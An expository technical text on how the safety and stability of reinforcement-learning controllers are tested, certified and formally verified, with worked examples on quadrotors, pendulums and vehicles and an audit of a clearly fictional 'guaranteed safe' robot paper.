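If a controller violates a limit in a fraction p of its runs, the chance of seeing no violation in 300 independent runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.01. So after 300 runs without a violation, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the violation rate is at most about 1%. After n such runs the bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of one in a million requires about three million runs without a violation.

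Here n is the number of runs of a single controller, rather than the number of steps, because the steps within a run depend on each other. Kaypak and colleagues saw no violations in 200 episodes with each of their controllers, which puts an upper bound of about 1.5% on each controller's violation rate.

The bound holds only for conditions like those in the test. In Kushwaha and Biron's 2D quadrotor task, controllers trained with the attainable target failed in 8% of test episodes under the original limits. All the failures came from one of the 12 starting states, which lay 1.3 cm below the upper limit of the flight space. Making the quadrotor 5% lighter raised the failure rate to 64%.

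### A certificate from 19 episodes

Kushwaha and Biron also tested whether L falls on the simulated quadrotor itself, and not just in the linear model. They used conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs no model of the system. They froze each trained policy, ran 19 new episodes and gave each episode a score, the largest value over its steps of

max(0, L(next state) − 0.05) / L(state)

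An episode in which the quadrotor failed got an infinite score. Let ρ be the highest of the 19 scores. If a 20th episode starts from the same distribution, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new one exceeds ρ with a probability of at most 1 in 20. With 95% probability, the new episode therefore satisfies

L(next state) ≤ ρ L(state) + 0.05

at every step. If ρ is below 1, L after k steps is at most ρᵏ times its starting value plus 0.05/(1 − ρ).

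The 95% is a probability over the random draw of all 20 episodes, calculated before the first 19 are known. If those 19 happen to be easy, ρ will be too low. With 95% confidence, 19 episodes show only that at least 85% of future episodes will stay within the resulting ρ. Raising that share to 99% at the same confidence takes 299 episodes, as many as plain testing needs.

When the quadrotor only had to hold a position in 2D, ρ was about 0.98 for every learner except the method of Han and colleagues. This included plain soft actor-critic, which had trained without any Lyapunov function. The certificate is loose. With ρ = 0.98 the constant term is 2.5, and Kushwaha and Biron had scaled L to average 1 over the flights used to fit the model, so the bound allows the quadrotor to stay farther from its goal than it typically was in those flights. On the tracking tasks, ρ was at least 1 for all but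 three trained controllers, so it did not show convergence for the others. Kushwaha and Biron treat ρ as a diagnostic and not as evidence of stability.

### A theorem that never applies

*Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* aims at a stronger conclusion, that the expected squared distance from the goal tends to zero. Its test uses M runs of T steps and requires

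average of [ L(next state) − L(state) + κc ] ≤ −ε

where c is the squared distance from the goal, capped at c_max. As in the theorem behind the Lyapunov critic, L may be at most a₂c. If the runs are also long enough, namely

T ≥ (B/ε)^(1/(1−q)), with B = (a₂ + κ) c_max and q between 0 and 1,

the system is stable with a probability of at least

1 − exp( −2M (ε − 2B T^(q−1))² / B₂² ), with B₂ = (2a₂ + κ) c_max.

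A given controller is either stable or not, so this probability can only describe the sampling. It limits how often an unstable controller passes because the sampled runs were unrepresentative. This interpretation is valid only if those runs played no part in training, but the paper's algorithm stops training as soon as its latest runs pass the test.

The two conditions also contradict each other, which is a more serious problem. Since L lies between 0 and a₂c_max, it cannot fall by more than a₂c_max/T per step on average over a run. The test requires an average fall of at least ε per step, so it can pass only if T ≤ a₂c_max/ε. The theorem requires T to be at least B/ε, which is larger, so no run length satisfies both conditions and the theorem as stated certifies no controller. With the paper's settings and the smallest a₂ they allow, the test can pass only in runs of up to 100,000 steps,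 while the theorem applies only to runs of at least 150,000.

In the paper's cart-pole simulation, the trained controller settled from several starting positions, while one trained with REINFORCE kept oscillating. This result does not depend on the theorem, but it is ordinary test evidence and covers only those few starting positions.

### Proving a condition in every state

Formal verification proves that a condition holds at every state in a region, instead of checking it only at sampled states. Certifying a filter that uses a learned h requires a proof that h is a valid barrier function. If the actor runs without a filter, the proof must show that the actor's own action meets the barrier condition.

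A satisfiability solver can check the condition by searching for a state that violates it or proving that none exists. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that such solvers scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors. Mixed-integer programming, another exact method, is limited to piecewise-linear networks and works best on shallow ones.

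The faster alternative is to enclose the network between straight lines. Take the vehicle that sets its speed directly, with η = 0.1 and 0.1 s steps. The barrier condition then says that its speed in m/s may not exceed its distance h from the wall in metres. Suppose the actor is a tiny network that outputs

v = 1.2 max(0, h − 0.5) − 1.2 max(0, h − 1.5)

The vehicle stands still within 0.5 m of the wall and never exceeds 1.2 m/s. To check all distances from 0 to 4 m at once, we replace the first maximum with 0.875h, which is never smaller in this range, and the second with zero, which is never larger. This gives v ≤ 1.05h, which is slightly too weak to prove v ≤ h. We then split the range at 2 m. In the lower half, the first maximum is at most 0.75h, so v ≤ 0.9h. In the upper half, both maxima are linear and v is exactly 1.2, which is below h because h is at least 2. The condition therefore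 holds at every distance in the range, not only at those tested.

The verifier α,β-CROWN automates this process, called branch and bound. It first searches for a counterexample by following gradients. If it finds none, it bounds the whole region at once and then splits the parts that remain undecided, handling tens of thousands of them in parallel. It returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". According to *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026), it also returns "unknown" when it reaches its time limit, so that result doesn't establish whether the condition holds.

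Whether a proof succeeds often depends on how it handles the shape of the set where h ≥ 0 and the states near the goal. The verifier works on boxes, but the set is usually curved. According to Li and colleagues, requiring the condition throughout the box is likely to fail even for a valid certificate. They instead use the verifier to show that each state in the box either lies outside the set or meets the condition. For Lyapunov functions, L and its decrease both shrink to zero at the goal, so even a tiny bounding error there makes the proof fail. Allowing a small tolerance or using a separate local proof avoids this. *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses a satisfiability solver for a quadratic Lyapunov function and α,β-CROWN for a neural one.

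### How large a network one can verify

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to continuous time, where the condition contains the gradient of h multiplied by the dynamics. It bounds the gradient, the dynamics and their products separately, and splits the state space into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. The table compares this method, run on one consumer graphics card, with the satisfiability solver dReal on different benchmark systems, one per row.

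| Neurons per layer | Regions examined | Linear bounds | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not applicable |

Networks with the same layers took from under two seconds to 36 minutes to check, so network size alone does not predict how long checking takes. The method split the state space most finely where the condition held by only a small margin. The number of state variables also affects the time, since cutting each variable's range into ten pieces gives a million boxes for six variables and ten billion for ten.

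Verifiers' performance also varies from problem to problem. *Hyperlyve* (2026) reports that its verifier for neural Lyapunov functions was faster than α,β-CROWN in all its tests. It verified an 80-neuron network in 1,519 s, while α,β-CROWN timed out without a result.

A failed proof can still be useful because a counterexample identifies a state where the certificate is wrong. Counterexample-guided training adds these states to the training data, retrains the network and runs the verifier again. Retraining can create new violations elsewhere, so the proof must hold for the final network.

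### Letting L rise for a few steps

An ordinary Lyapunov test can reject a stable controller, such as one that swings up a pendulum with a weak motor, because L has to fall at every step. Discounted value functions can fail the test for the same reason. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, require a decrease only on a weighted average over the next M steps:

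(1/M) [ σ₁L(x₁) + … + σ_M L(x_M) ] < L(x)

The weights σ are non-negative, average at least 1 and may depend on the state x. Suppose L is 1.0 now and will be 1.2, 1.1 and 0.5 over the next three steps. With all weights equal to 1, the weighted average is 0.93, which is below 1.0, so the state passes even though L rises at first. When a state x passes, at least one of the next M values of L must be below L(x), and the same argument applies again from the state with that lower value. If the policy is also Lipschitz continuous, this proves asymptotic stability.

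To certify a trained policy, Long and colleagues add a learned correction to its value function and train a second network to choose the weights.

In one discrete-time linear example, the next state is 2x + u and the cost is x² + u². The optimal policy for discount factor γ is stable exactly when γ > 1/3. Matrix inequalities based on a one-step decrease prove stability only for γ > 0.81, and a two-step version proves it for γ > 0.62. However, this gain comes from the proof technique. With a single state variable, x² falls at every step under any of the stable policies, so they all have an ordinary Lyapunov function.

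The pendulum is a better case for the method. Its motor supplied a fifth of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal, and Long and colleagues certified policies from three learning algorithms with M = 15. The condition held in all 10,000 sampled states. On a cart-pole swing-up task with M = 20, it held in all one million. By the rule for clean tests, at most about 0.03% of pendulum states and 0.0003% of cart-pole states drawn in the same way violate it. This is strong statistical evidence, but the researchers did not formally verify these policies. They also excluded a small ball around the goal because learned policies often settle near the goal rather than at it.

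α,β-CROWN formally verified smaller controllers trained together with their certificates, on systems with up to six state variables. For a pendulum, increasing the number of steps in the certificate from M = 1 to M = 3 roughly doubled the certified region, from 42.9 to 89.6 units of volume. For a 2D quadrotor the gain was only 10%, and verification took longer in every case. A multi-step certificate also does not guarantee forward invariance, so the certified region cannot serve as a safe set, since the system may leave it before returning and converging.

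### Safety by simulating a way back

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) presents PS2-RL, a method that avoids verifying a large network. It needs a proof only for a small base set around an equilibrium, where a linear controller keeps the system safe. A learned backup policy steers the system into this set. At every step, the program simulates the backup policy for T seconds from the current state and sets h to the smaller of the lowest safety margin along the simulated path and the margin by which the path ends inside the base set.

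For the braking vehicle, the base set could be a standstill and the backup policy full braking at 3 m/s². Starting 3 m from the wall at 4 m/s, the simulated vehicle stops with 0.33 m to spare, so h is positive. Starting 2 m away at the same speed, it reaches the wall before stopping, so h is negative. The same simulation method would work for a quadrotor for which nobody can write down a stopping-distance formula.

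The backup network needs no certificate because the program checks its effect by simulation each time. If the network can bring the system back from one state, it can also do so from the next state on its path, so the filter always has at least one permitted action. A poor backup policy makes the filter more restrictive because fewer states pass the simulation. To train the backup policy, Yun and colleagues give a reward of βᴺ for reaching the base set safely in N steps, with β below 1, and no reward for a failure. They then train the main actor through a differentiable filter with one linear constraint for each point on the simulated path.

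The filtered system provably stays safe for any main actor, trained or not, if the model is deterministic and exactly known and the backup policy succeeds from the starting state. Safety between control steps also requires a high enough control rate. The proof covers the main actor's training but not that of the backup policy, which learns partly from simulated failures. Any model error can also build up over the T-second predicted path, whereas an ordinary filter predicts only one step.

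In the main test, a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables had to follow a vertical loop that reached 3.5 m while staying under a 3 m ceiling, so some position error was unavoidable. Yun and colleagues trained each method ten times and flew 1,000 episodes per controller. The position error is the average over the middle half of the training runs.

| Method | Position error | Safe episodes |
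|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup policy | 0.59 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup policy | 1.34 m | 100% |
| High-order barrier filter | 3.71 m | 100% |
| Large penalty, no filter | 1.14 m | 99.9% |

The learned backup policy could recover from 84% of the states relevant to the task, compared with 60% for the hand-designed one, which explains the closer tracking. The high-order filter could correct only the thrust, because the turning rates first appear in a higher derivative of the altitude than the thrust does. Training took about 13.5 hours on one graphics processor, and each filtered action took 0.62 ms.

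On an easier lane-keeping task, the large-penalty approach, like PS2-RL, had no violations in 10,000 test episodes. But it had no safety proof, and on the quadrotor it broke the limit in about one episode in a thousand. PS2-RL depends on its filter, and no quadrotor episode was safe when the filter was removed after training.

### Auditing a claim

A fictional paper claims "guaranteed safe and stable" navigation for a warehouse robot. Its method learns h from laser scans and trains an actor with a barrier filter and a Lyapunov critic. The paper proves that the safe set is forward invariant if h is valid, and that the expected distance from the goal tends to zero if L falls on average. In a check of h at 100,000 random states, the barrier condition failed at 40. The real robot then drove 30 times without the filter and had no collisions.

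| What to ask | What the paper reports | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Which states? | The theorem covers every state with h ≥ 0, but every test run began at least 1 m from a shelf | The tests say little about starts close to a shelf |
| Which model? | A point whose velocity the controller sets directly | The proof ignores braking distance, model error and false sensor readings |
| Training or deployment? | 212 collisions in simulation before h was accurate | The guarantee does not cover training |
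| Every step or on average? | The barrier condition applies at every step, the decrease condition to batch averages | "Stable" describes an average over runs, and a single run may stray far from the goal |
| Filter on or off? | On in the theorem, off on the real robot | The theorem does not apply to the robot that the authors tested |
| Who verified the certificate? | The authors, by sampling | The 40 failures are counterexamples, so h is not valid and the theorem's premise is false |

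The last row alone rules out the word "guaranteed". Even with a failure rate of 0.04%, a robot that often passes through one of the bad states will fail often. The 30 runs without a collision put an upper bound of about 10% on the collision rate per run.

The robot completed 30 runs without a filter and without a collision, from starts at least 1 m from the shelves. A stronger claim would require retraining h on the 40 counterexamples, using a verifier to prove the new h for a model that includes braking, publishing the network so that others can repeat the proof, and leaving the filter on. About 300 collision-free runs with the filter on would then lower the upper bound on the collision rate to 1%.
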